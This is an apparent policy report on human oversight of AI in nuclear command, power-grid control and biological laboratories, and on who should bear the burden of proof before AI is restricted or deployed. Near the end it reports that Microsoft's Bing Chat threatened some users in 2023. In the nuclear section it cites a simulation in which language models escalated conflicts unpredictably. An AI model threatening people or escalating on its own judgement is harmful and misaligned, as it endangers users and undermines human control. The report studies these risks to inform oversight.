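The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution adopted on 1 December, goes further and demands human control and oversight of the whole command system. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies that put this into practice. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among those against. No nuclear weapon state supported it, according to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies. The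 Assembly put the subject on its agenda for 2026. Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reports that this December the 75 countries in the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control, at a conference that the nuclear powers did not attend.

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had taken no clear official position on AI in nuclear systems, and that governments which promise human control haven't settled which actions it covers. Participants in a 2025 workshop knew of no American guidance or measurements for judging a proposed use of AI. A government can therefore keep its promise without showing that human control works.

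### A numerical limit on accidental launch

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) want governments to commit to a result rather than a particular method. They borrow the idea from reactor regulation, where the authorities can set a safety target and let the operator choose how to meet it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission illustrates this with a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by a ripcord or an automatic device.

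Countries would first agree that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use. They would then turn this into a measurable objective, such as keeping the risk of an accidental launch below one in 10 million a year. Each country would use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the total risk from its mix of AI, ordinary software and staff. If that risk was too high, the country would have to remove a risky use of AI or strengthen a safeguard.

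Saltini and Pan illustrate the method with an event tree, a diagram that starts with one mishap and shows what happens if each safeguard works or fails. In their example, an AI invents threat data. Other systems may correct the data automatically, or staff may notice the error when they check the original source. If both safeguards fail, someone uses the false data to prepare a strike recommendation, which the leader may still reject. Saltini and Pan give no probabilities, so the ones below are illustrative.

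| Step | Staff check the original data | Staff see only AI-filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| False threat reports | 1 a year | 1 a year |
| Other systems fail to correct the report | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Staff fail to catch it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| The leader fails to reject the recommendation | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Accidental launch | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 200,000 a year |

When staff check the original data, the system's risk just meets the limit. When they see only what the AI has passed on, the risk is 50 times the limit. Both arrangements have a human in the loop, so both would satisfy a promise of human control. This seems to be the strongest argument for the proposal.

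The tree also shows how much an AI system would have to improve the warnings to make up for weakening the human check. If it cut false reports from one a year to one a decade but left staff dependent on its output, the risk of an accidental launch would still be five times what it was before. To keep the risk from rising, it would have to cut false reports to one in 50 years.

### Petrov, the training tape and Sagan

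On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles and partly because ground radars showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

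Petrov later said he had been only about half sure. He also thought that colleagues with purely military training would have reported an attack. Any estimate of how often the human check fails therefore depends on how many other officers on the rota would have reasoned as he did.

In November 1979, screens at the US warning centre showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training tape into a working computer. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have concluded that the attack was real, since a realistic tape supplies the same data that sensors would produce in a real attack. But this depends on where the AI gets its data. Staff found the mistake within minutes by checking the satellites and radars directly, which showed no missiles. An AI with its own link to the sensors might have found the same mismatch, while a person who saw only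 the affected screens would have had little chance of noticing it. A separate source of data may matter more here than whether the checker is human.

*The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, uses the history of American nuclear weapons to compare Perrow's theory of normal accidents with the more optimistic view of high-reliability organisations. Sagan found a long series of close calls and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. The history had seemed to favour the optimists because no accident had set off a nuclear explosion or a war.

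One false warning came during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, when radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. A test tape simulating such an attack had been running when a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators confused the two. A similar accident in 1979 suggests that the lesson had not lasted. Sagan found that military organisations often made it harder to learn from mistakes by concealing them or blaming individuals.

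Sagan also found safeguards that created new dangers. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The bomber had been circling there to confirm whether the base still existed if the base's communications failed, so an engineer drawing an event tree in 1967 would probably have counted it as a safeguard. If the aircraft had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have lost the radar and the bomber at once, as in a Soviet attack.

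### How often people accept bad advice

Experiments in other fields suggest that a human check could quite plausibly fail half the time. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always right. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention certain events, the students using it responded correctly to only 59% of them, while students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events. When the aid wrongly told students to act, they did so about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

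Professionals can also be misled by suggestions they believe come from an AI. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with the help of such suggestions. Radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

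Nuclear warning staff may do much better than this, since commanders select and drill them carefully. Knowledge of AI may also help. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 people in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too much, but this levelled off among those who knew more. Still, a government should measure how often its staff reject false warnings before claiming they miss only one in 100. The framework memo from the Federation of American Scientists recommends testing AI together with its operators when they are tired, distracted or under pressure.

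The measurements would also need to be repeated, because staff who rely on a machine may lose the skills they need to check it, as the 2025 workshop report warns. Saltini and Pan point out that operators may also distrust an AI so much that they hesitate when it is right, so the tests would have to include genuine warnings.

### The Minab strike

On 28 February this year, at the start of the US-Israeli war with Iran, a conventional strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) treats the strike as a warning about relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them.

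AI's role in the strike is disputed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), the software company Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Palantir's Maven system, which reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played.

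The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so outsiders can't tell whether an AI suggested the school in Minab as a target, repeated an old record that people had entered, or had no part in the mistake. The case can't yet be used to estimate how often staff accept bad advice from AI. But it suggests that a military should have to show it can reconstruct what its AI did in a conventional war before it uses AI in nuclear planning.

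### Can anyone prove one in 10 million?

A government could try to support the event tree's figures with tests. By the rule of three, the automatic checks would have to correct 300 false reports without a miss to support their figure of one in 100, and the staff would have to correct another 300 to support theirs. To support one in 1,000 for the last safeguard, the national leader would have to receive a convincing false warning in 3,000 exercises and never order a launch. At one exercise a week, this would take 58 years, and the exercises would have to be repeated for each new leader.

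Su and colleagues note that there have been too few real crises to train an AI on, which also means there are too few to test it on. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) warns that a warning algorithm trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks could learn signals that mean nothing in practice. It might then mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear one. A test based on the same simulations would miss the error.

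An attacker could also change the probabilities. The tree assumes that false reports arrive at random and that other systems usually correct them, but an attacker might tamper with the training data or forge a video of a leader to support a false warning. If an attacker could get one false report a year past the automatic checks, and staff saw only AI-filtered data, the risk would be one in 2,000 a year, or 5,000 times the limit.

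The tree may also be missing branches, like the bomber at Thule. A 1% chance that it omits a route to accidental launch with a risk of one in 10,000 a year would bring the expected risk to about 11 times the limit, even if every number in the tree is right. Ord and colleagues raised the same problem about the Large Hadron Collider. Most of the tree depends on how people behave, which is harder to measure than the melting point of a warhead part.

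Secrecy makes the limit hard to enforce between countries. Saltini and Pan object that rules against particular uses of AI would be very difficult to verify, but a numerical limit looks no easier to verify. A rival would need to see the warning system, the staff's test results and the launch procedures, which no nuclear power is likely to reveal.

The proposal's two goals can also conflict. Nobody knows the present risk of an accidental launch, but suppose it is one in 10,000 a year and an AI system would halve it. The AI would meet the goal of not increasing the risk, but the risk from the whole system would still be 500 times the numerical limit. Rejecting the AI for that reason would leave the higher risk in place.

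Saltini and Pan acknowledge much of this. They say risk assessment handles human and organisational failures poorly, so they would also keep several layers of safeguards. They accept that countries may be unable to estimate the risk confidently, or may decide that even one in 10 million is too high. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control achieves alone.

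The method is more convincing for comparing designs than for certifying one. Giving staff only AI-filtered data made the illustrative system 50 times more likely to fail, and that ratio would hold if the leader failed one time in ten instead of one in 1,000. An engineer who doesn't know the total risk of nuclear war can still learn from the comparison that staff need their own access to the sensors.

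### Banning some jobs and judging the others

A country can also rule out some uses of AI without estimating any probabilities. The 2025 workshop report recommends keeping AI out of the most sensitive parts of nuclear command, such as launch authority. The Arms Control Association's 2024 paper proposes separating early warning from the system that authorises launch, so that a person has to carry information between them. This would prevent a false warning from automatically becoming an order, but that person could still be relying on AI-filtered data.

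Lin doubts that countries could verify an international ban. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but inspectors would have to examine the code running on a computer, and a determined government could disguise its purpose. A country can still adopt a ban for its own protection without a rival's permission or inspection.

For other uses Lin proposes six conditions, each of which makes a use less risky:

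- mistakes have minor consequences;
- companies already use AI for something similar;
- people have time to review the output;
- they can compare it with a clear right answer;
- the rest of the system works without the AI;
- an independent mechanism can limit the damage if the AI fails.

He doesn't combine the conditions into one score, because they measure different things. Predictive maintenance can meet most of the conditions. After several years of shadow running, engineers could compare the predictions with the parts that actually failed. The evidence would be much like that for an AI that maintains airliners.

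Option planning meets few of Lin's conditions, especially in a crisis. Nobody can say afterwards whether a rejected option would have ended a war or made it worse, so there is no right answer to score the AI against. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of countries in a simulated conflict, and all five sometimes escalated unpredictably. Those models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but even a better model would not solve the scoring problem. It would be safer to start with plans made in peacetime, because staff have months to check them.

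Shanahan is more cautious than Lin about the effects of combining several AI systems. He wants governments to start from the precautionary principle and trace how AI in conventional weapons and intelligence networks could affect a nuclear decision. He thinks some uses, such as designing safer warheads, are clearly valuable, but he would consider outright prohibitions if a study found that the combined effects could lead to a mistaken launch. His approach puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to add the AI, but he doesn't say what standard of proof they must meet.

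It is hard to think of any test that could justify letting AI authorise a launch. The AI would have to distinguish real attacks from false alarms in conditions that have never occurred, and nothing could undo a mistake once the warheads had exploded. Lin knows of no serious proposal to give AI this decision, so a ban would also have few drawbacks.

### Fewer false alarms and faster rivals

AI's best claim to reducing the risk is in early warning. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to remove false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI could also compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or detect that a sensor has started to malfunction. Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, says in the ChinaTalk interview that AI belongs throughout the command system,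 and that only the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the president.

Some of these claims can be tested. Countries launch rockets and test missiles every year, so a developer could use shadow running to check the software against real launches. If the software correctly identifies 1,000 launches in a row, its chance of missing a similar launch is probably below three in 1,000. The developer must report missed launches as well as false alarms.

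A good record of detecting missiles could give a government strong evidence for using AI to identify a missile, but almost none for using it to identify an attack. As Agahi points out, deciding whether a launch is a threat requires political and military context that the AI may lack. Petrov relied partly on such context when he asked whether an American attack would begin with five missiles.

Supporters also argue that rivals won't wait to adopt AI. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, who said that during the May 2025 conflict Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian missile carried a nuclear warhead. They see such short warning as a strong incentive to add AI. Saltini and Pan expect countries that feel weaker than their rivals to accept more risk for speed.

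A rival's progress can make a fast warning system more valuable without making it more accurate. If India improved its missiles, Pakistan would have less time to catch an AI's mistakes, so it would need better evidence that the AI made few of them. AI also may not give leaders more time. Participants in the 2025 workshop worried that quicker analysis would encourage quicker decisions and speed up the conflict.

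The workshop report recommends comparing AI with other ways to gain time, including changes in doctrine. Many nuclear dangers come from the option of launching on warning, before an enemy's missiles can destroy one's own. Lin notes that a country that gave up its vulnerable silo-based missiles would no longer need to launch them on warning. It could rely on submarines and wait for a nuclear explosion to confirm the attack, so a false alarm from a training tape or an AI would not be enough to trigger a launch. The country would have to be confident that its submarines and leadership could survive a first strike. That is also difficult to prove, particularly if rivals use AI to search for submarines.

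## What evidence is asked of AI in power grids and biological laboratories?

Electricity companies and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens answer to outside inspectors, while nuclear forces mostly do not. The inspectors already set stricter requirements where an accident would be worse, but these requirements mostly depend on the substation, the control centre or the pathogen. An AI system can go from giving advice to running equipment without changing any of those, so the requirements may stay the same even though the system has much more direct control.

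### Impact tiers on the North American grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for the high-voltage grid, and they bind American companies once the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Under NERC's *CIP-002-8* (2024), each company sorts its own grid computers into three tiers:

| Impact | Where the computers are |
|---|---|
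| High | Control centres that oversee a whole region, and those that run the most important plants, lines and substations |
| Medium | Smaller control centres, power plants of 1,500 megawatts or more, 500-kilovolt lines and large substations |
| Low | The remaining control centres, plants and substations that the standard covers |

The ratings depend on the characteristics of a company's facilities, according to FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026), issued in March. For many substations, the rating is based on a point total, with 1,300 points for each line between 300 and 499 kilovolts and 700 for each line between 200 and 299 kilovolts. A substation connected to at least three others is medium-impact if its total is above 3,000. Such a substation with three 345-kilovolt lines has 3,900 points and is medium-impact, while one with four 230-kilovolt lines has 2,800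 and stays in the low tier.

If the grid operator's switching model opened breakers at both substations, it would have the same authority at each but fall into different tiers, which is reasonable because more damage can be done at the larger substation. The weakness is that within a single control centre, an adviser and a controller would normally share a tier, even though staff can reject the adviser's suggestions.

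The standard takes some account of what a system does. An automatic scheme that can cut off 300 megawatts of customer demand "without human operator initiation" is rated medium-impact, and so is an automated switching system whose failure would breach certain critical operating limits. NERC's glossary also excludes any device that couldn't harm the grid within 15 minutes, a rough measure of the time available for correction. The log-summarising job would almost certainly fall outside the standard for that reason. The adviser would probably fall inside it, but the company decides that itself.

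A higher tier mostly brings stricter security, such as tighter control over who can log in, but the company doesn't have to show that the software gives good answers. A model could therefore meet every security rule for a high-impact control centre and still recommend opening the wrong breaker. The evidence NERC accepts for the sorting into tiers includes dated lists of systems, which a senior manager must review and approve at least every 15 months.

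Almost all of NERC's security standards predate generative AI and do not address it, as a post on the industry forum Energy Central points out. Updates to AI tools are a particular problem for CIP-010, the NERC standard that requires companies to record the configuration of their more important systems and control changes to it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a consultancy's blog post from September, warns that a vendor can change how an AI tool behaves without altering anything in that record.

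### Many small sites

NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) finds that most of the grid's operational technology, the computers that monitor and control equipment, now sits outside the medium and high tiers. Wind farms, solar farms and batteries account for part of the change. An attacker who took over many of these small sites at once could cause a large failure, although each site alone would matter little. In March, FERC (2026) approved stronger security rules for the low tier.

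An AI vendor could cause a similar failure by accident. Suppose 50 separately owned 100-megawatt plants run the same model. A bad update could disrupt 5,000 megawatts, more than three times the threshold for classing a single plant as medium-impact, yet all 50 plants would be in the low tier. A rule based on the AI would take into account how many sites share it.

In July 2025, NERC asked the industry to rank 34 security risks. Attacks on AI tools came 18th, according to *CIP Roadmap* (2026), a presentation by Texas RE, the regional body that oversees reliability in Texas. The ranking may partly reflect how little control utilities had given AI at the time. It is also weak evidence of how much utilities worried about AI making mistakes, because the entry was about attacks.

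NERC has published a white paper on AI in real-time operations, but it isn't binding. The regulators' most concrete recent work on AI concerns the electricity that data centres use. In July, FERC ordered NERC to write standards for connecting these large computing loads (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026), and NERC submitted its proposals in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026). These rules should help keep the grid stable when a data centre suddenly stops drawing power, but they don't cover an AI that operates the grid.

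Companies are adopting AI without waiting for such rules. The National Academies' *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the Electricity System* (2026), which announces an October workshop, describes them as quickly developing, testing and deploying AI tools, possibly including agents that act on their own. New York has audited how utilities use AI and cited risk in a "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

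### The alarm failure behind the 2003 blackout

The blackout of 14 August 2003 is good evidence against grading AI leniently when it only provides information.

At 2:14 that afternoon, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working. The software alerted staff to problems but couldn't operate any equipment. Nothing on their screens showed that it had stopped, so they took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. The servers running the software then failed. Computer support staff received automatic messages about the servers but didn't tell the control room.

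Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut off. Neighbouring companies telephoned about the disturbances, but FirstEnergy's operators saw no alarms and were slow to believe the trouble was on their own system. Soon after 4:05 another major line shut off, and the failure spread too quickly for anyone to stop. Within minutes about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power.

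A joint US-Canadian task force concluded in 2004 that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider collapse by cutting about 1,500 megawatts of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron before that last line failed. The operators had the authority to do this and nearly two hours to realise that they needed to. The alarm software was loosely coupled to the grid by those measures, but its failure kept the operators from using their time and authority.

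Besides the alarm failure, the task force blamed overgrown trees, FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own system, and weak support from the regional coordinator, whose main analysis tool was out of action for much of the afternoon. The coordinator should have been the independent check on FirstEnergy's control room, but it too was short of information. A regulator who graded the alarm and the analysis tool by how much authority they had would have put both in the lowest class.

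GE, which made the software, said that customers had run it for more than three million hours without exposing the bug. That is about 342 system-years, more than the 300 that the grid operator's switching model would need. By the rule of three, this record supports an upper limit of one such failure in about 114 system-years.

That limit averages over quiet and busy hours. The bug appeared when two parts of the program tried to change the same data at once, which is presumably more likely when many alarms arrive together. If one hour in 1,000 is an emergency, three million hours include only about 3,000 emergency hours, enough to support a limit of one failure per 1,000 emergency hours. A vendor whose adviser matters most during storms should therefore report its storm results separately.

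Since 2018, a NERC standard has required a monitor that warns control-room staff when their alarm processor fails. The rule therefore covers a tool that only informs people. The monitor would detect an AI alarm-sorter that stopped running, but perhaps not one that kept running and ranked the crucial alarm last. To find that problem, the operator would have to run the alarms from past emergencies through the model and check which ones it ranked too low.

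### Guidance and laws on AI in infrastructure

In December 2025, agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued advice for companies that add AI to industrial control systems. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) asks companies to understand the risks of AI, decide whether a particular job needs it, test and govern the models they use, and keep people overseeing the AI, with a safe fallback if it fails. CISA warns in particular that a model may become less accurate as the plant around it changes, and that AI may bypass a safety process.

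The agencies also advise against letting large language models make safety decisions in these settings. Under that advice, the grid operator could keep using AI for the log job and, with care, as an adviser, but it would struggle to justify giving AI the switching job. This is the closest that American guidance comes to grading AI by its role on the grid. The guidance sets no failure rate, and because it is voluntary, a company can ignore it without losing permission to connect anything.

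The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, classes an AI system as high-risk based on what it does. This includes any system that is a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider, usually the developer, must analyse the risks, test the system, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it. These duties are separate from those on developers of general-purpose models. The EU had planned to apply the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026, but this year it postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems on the market before then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

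An AI version of FirstEnergy's alarm software would probably qualify as a safety component, because its failure could endanger people and property. It is less clear whether a model that does routine switching would qualify, because the Act's introductory text describes the safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect it but aren't needed for it to function. A company could argue that the grid needs the switching model to function. If that argument succeeded, the Act would require more evidence about the alarm software than about the model that controls the grid.

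For this category, the Act also lets providers assess their own compliance. They must produce the evidence, but no outside body has to approve the system before they sell it. National authorities can demand the records later.

The Act is stronger on changes in how a model is used. If a utility buys a general-purpose model to summarise logs and then turns it into a safety component, the utility takes on the provider's duties. It would have to produce evidence for the new use even if the model hadn't changed.

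Montana's Right to Compute Act, from 2025, requires much less. If an AI system controls a critical facility "in whole or in part", whoever deploys it must write a risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The policy is due after deployment, so it can't serve as evidence for deciding whether to connect the AI. The requirement also applies only to AI that controls a facility, so an AI alarm system like FirstEnergy's could fall outside it. Elsewhere, the act lets the state restrict private computing only as far as is demonstrably necessary, which puts the burden of justifying restrictions on the government. Ohio legislators introduced a similar bill the same year.

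### Biosafety levels and select agents

American laboratories grade their precautions on a scale of four biosafety levels, which a manual from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) sets out:

| Level | Typical hazard | Example | Main additional precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Standard good practice |
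| 2 | Moderate hazard to staff | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, and ventilated cabinets for work that may create droplets |
| 3 | Serious or deadly disease that people can catch by breathing it in | Tuberculosis bacteria | Inward airflow and two sets of self-closing doors |
| 4 | Deadly disease, often with no vaccine or treatment | Ebola virus | Air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets, in an isolated area |

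Laboratories are supposed to set the biosafety level by assessing the planned work as well as the pathogen. The same microbe may need a higher level if a procedure is more likely to put it into the air. An AI that planned riskier procedures could therefore raise the required level, but only because the biological work had changed.

Under the manual, a Level 3 laboratory should also verify its containment before opening, and retest it every year and after significant modifications. A new ventilation system would call for retesting, but a new AI that chose the overnight experiments probably wouldn't, even though it might affect the risk just as much.

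The manual is advice, though funding conditions and other rules often require laboratories to follow it. The law is much stricter for "select agents", the roughly 60 pathogens and toxins on a federal list of those that could seriously threaten health or agriculture. A laboratory must register with the CDC or the Department of Agriculture before holding one. It must also identify the people, rooms and work involved, and pass inspections. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. If the laboratory wants to change its activities, it must first get its registration amended.

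This puts the burden of proof on the laboratory, and the government can refuse permission. But the background checks apply only to people, and no such check exists for an AI system that directs a robot arm in a registered room. The rules also don't state whether handing the planning to an AI counts as a change of activity, so a cautious laboratory would ask first.

### Screening DNA orders

Much biological research starts with an order to a company that makes DNA. Many of these companies compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering the DNA. The same screening applies whether a scientist or an AI designed the sequence, so it is a useful safeguard between computer and laboratory, much like the interlock at a substation.

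Screening has been largely voluntary in the United States. A 2024 federal framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 an executive order gave officials 90 days to revise the framework, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025, and Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 to require it in the United States. As long as screening is optional in some places, its value depends partly on whether customers can go to a company that doesn't screen.

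Screening software also needs new tests as AI improves. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that some screening tools had missed AI-redesigned versions of proteins of concern. After the vendors updated their software, the tools caught about 97% of the designs judged most likely to work. A safeguard that misses about three in 100 is still far weaker than the interlock that had to miss fewer than one in 1,000, and the customer check is partly meant to make up the difference.

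### AI that informs people and AI that runs equipment

A chatbot that answers biology questions has no connection to any laboratory, and laboratory rules don't apply to it. Its advice becomes dangerous only if someone has the skill, materials and intention to use it. The advice is therefore only loosely coupled to harm for any single user, but the developer may have hundreds of millions of users and can't inspect what they do. AI companies' capability thresholds for biology are meant to address this kind of risk.

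Knowledge tests and laboratory trials can support different conclusions about such chatbots. In April 2025 the research group SecureBio and its partners published a test of practical virology knowledge. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%, while expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions matched to their specialities. Active Site, another research group, then ran a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted safe laboratory tasks over several weeks. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet.

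The trial measured something closer to the real concern, since a person can know an answer and still fail to make an experiment work. But those percentages come from roughly four finishers in one group and five in the other, so the trial couldn't rule out a moderate benefit from AI. It also used models from mid-2025, and a developer who wants to rely on a result like this needs to repeat the trial as models improve, which is slow and expensive.

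AI can also direct laboratory equipment, and evidence about its use can come from the laboratory where it operates. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The model designed experiments, robots carried them out, and the model used the results to design the next round. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. People still prepared the ingredients and loaded the machines. Software checked each design before it ran, mainly to make sure the robots could carry it out.

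These reactions were a sensible place to start because they used the contents of cells instead of living cells, so nothing in them could reproduce and spread. The result is evidence that a model can run a productive series of experiments in a harmless setting. It is very weak evidence for letting a model direct work on a dangerous pathogen, just as success with one rural breaker wouldn't justify connecting a national control centre.

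The US has no licence specifically for AI that runs a laboratory. The approvals a laboratory needs depend on the biology and on who funds the work. Institutions that receive NIH funding for work with engineered DNA must have a biosafety committee of at least five people, two of them from outside the institution. The committee reviews the organisms, genes and containment, though many low-risk experiments are exempt. A private company without such funding may follow the same rules voluntarily. The rules do not require a test of the AI's judgement in either case.

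### What happens when the AI's role changes

| Setting | Who reviews | What they see | If the AI moves from advice to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American grid | The utility, subject to audits | Lists of systems and security records | The security tier may change; nobody has to retest the model's answers |
| EU infrastructure, from December 2027 | The provider, subject to later checks | Risk analysis, test results and technical records | New duties apply if the AI becomes a safety component |
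| Montana infrastructure | The deployer | Its own risk policy | The duty to write a policy begins |
| DNA orders | The DNA company, often voluntarily | The sequence and the customer | Screening stays the same |
| Select-agent laboratory | CDC or the Department of Agriculture | People, rooms, pathogens and planned work | The laboratory may need an amended registration |
| Other automated laboratory | A biosafety committee, where NIH rules apply | Organisms, genes and containment | Usually nothing, unless the biology changes |

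The select-agent programme has the strongest outside review in the table, but that review covers almost everything except the AI. The EU's rules require a review of the AI itself, but mostly leave the first one to the company selling it. An American utility may use AI whose advice neither outsiders nor the vendor have reviewed, since the utility's auditors check security and the vendor has no general duty to show that the advice is sound.

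Suppose a Level 2 laboratory uses a model to propose experiments, and a scientist approves each batch. The laboratory later lets the model send its designs straight to the robots overnight. Its committee may have nothing new to review, because the microbes, the room and the biosafety level are the same, even though no person now checks the designs before the robots run them.

A laboratory can wait for human approval more easily than a grid can. A controller may have seconds to open a breaker, whereas many experiments take hours or days. In the Ginkgo project, approving experiments by the round would have required six decisions instead of 36,000. A reviewer could not read thousands of designs carefully in one sitting, but could check that every design used only approved ingredients. The laboratory could enforce this physically by stocking the robots with only those ingredients. An inspector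 can verify the stock without knowing how the model chooses its experiments.

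## Who should have to prove what before AI is restricted or deployed?

Few inspectors of power grids and laboratories can demand evidence about an AI system's judgement. Giving them that power would require new rules, and opponents often argue that nobody has shown such rules are needed. The burden of proof may therefore fall on governments that want to restrict AI, on developers that want to deploy it, or on both.

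A high standard of proof for the government can leave the developer with nothing to prove. Suppose a grid operator installs a switching model at ten substations, and the law lets the regulator set conditions only when it is 95% confident that the model fails more than once per 100 years per substation. One failure in the first year wouldn't be enough, because a model exactly at that limit would have a nearly 10% chance of at least one failure across the ten sites that year. The regulator would have to wait for a second failure, and each failure has a one-in-ten chance of causing a major blackout.

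If the vendor had the burden instead, it would need 300 system-years without a failure. A first year without failures would provide only ten system-years of data, too little for either side to prove its case, so whichever side had the burden would lose.

The regulator may also be unable to collect the evidence it needs, because the vendor has the test results and the utilities have the incident records.

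### The case for evidence first

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against mass-casualty harm. He argued that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

In *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers similarly called for "a high evidentiary standard" for the risks behind any "highly committal" policy, because lawmakers who misunderstand a risk may do more harm than good. For example, a rule that a person must approve every switching command on a power grid could add delay without adding a real check.

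Supporters of this view usually ask about marginal risk, the harm AI adds to what people could already do without it. The laboratory trial tested this by comparing novices using AI with novices using only the internet. A similar test of the switching model would compare its errors with those human operators already make.

All 17 researchers wrote about the subject again in 2025, with three others, and this time they wanted governments to help produce the evidence. They asked for incentives to test models before release, more disclosure of safety practices, monitoring of harm after deployment, and legal protection for outside researchers. After the veto, Newsom set up a working group to advise him, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). California passed a narrower law on frontier models three months later.

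### The warning from tobacco and fossil fuels

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demands for more evidence have often delayed regulation. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, described the demand for scientific proof as "a formula for inaction and delay".

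They also think the existing evidence about AI is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. The evidence can also miss rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine flights before it broke apart in 1986, and nine successes can rule out only failure rates above about 28%, with 95% confidence.

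The history is a good reason for suspicion, but it is selective. It lists cases in which governments waited too long, so it can't show how often waiting was right. The tobacco industry was also disputing strong evidence of harm that had already happened, while much of the argument about AI concerns disasters that haven't. Casper and his co-authors point out that five of the 17 researchers had company ties that the 2024 statement didn't list. The statement later gained a note that some signatories had other affiliations, without naming them. Policymakers should know about these ties, though having them doesn't make the researchers' argument wrong.

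Casper and colleagues' main proposal is to treat substantive rules and process rules differently. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, and weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks, report incidents or commission outside assessments. Weak evidence is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce more of it. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

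They call the paperwork burden "practically negligible" compared with the risks. That is probably true for the largest companies but less so for a small vendor, because even the lightest audit Brundage and colleagues propose would cost at least $300,000.

The two camps agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Both accept that a government needs more evidence for a ban than for a reporting requirement, and both want rules that produce evidence. They disagree about what should happen before that evidence is available.

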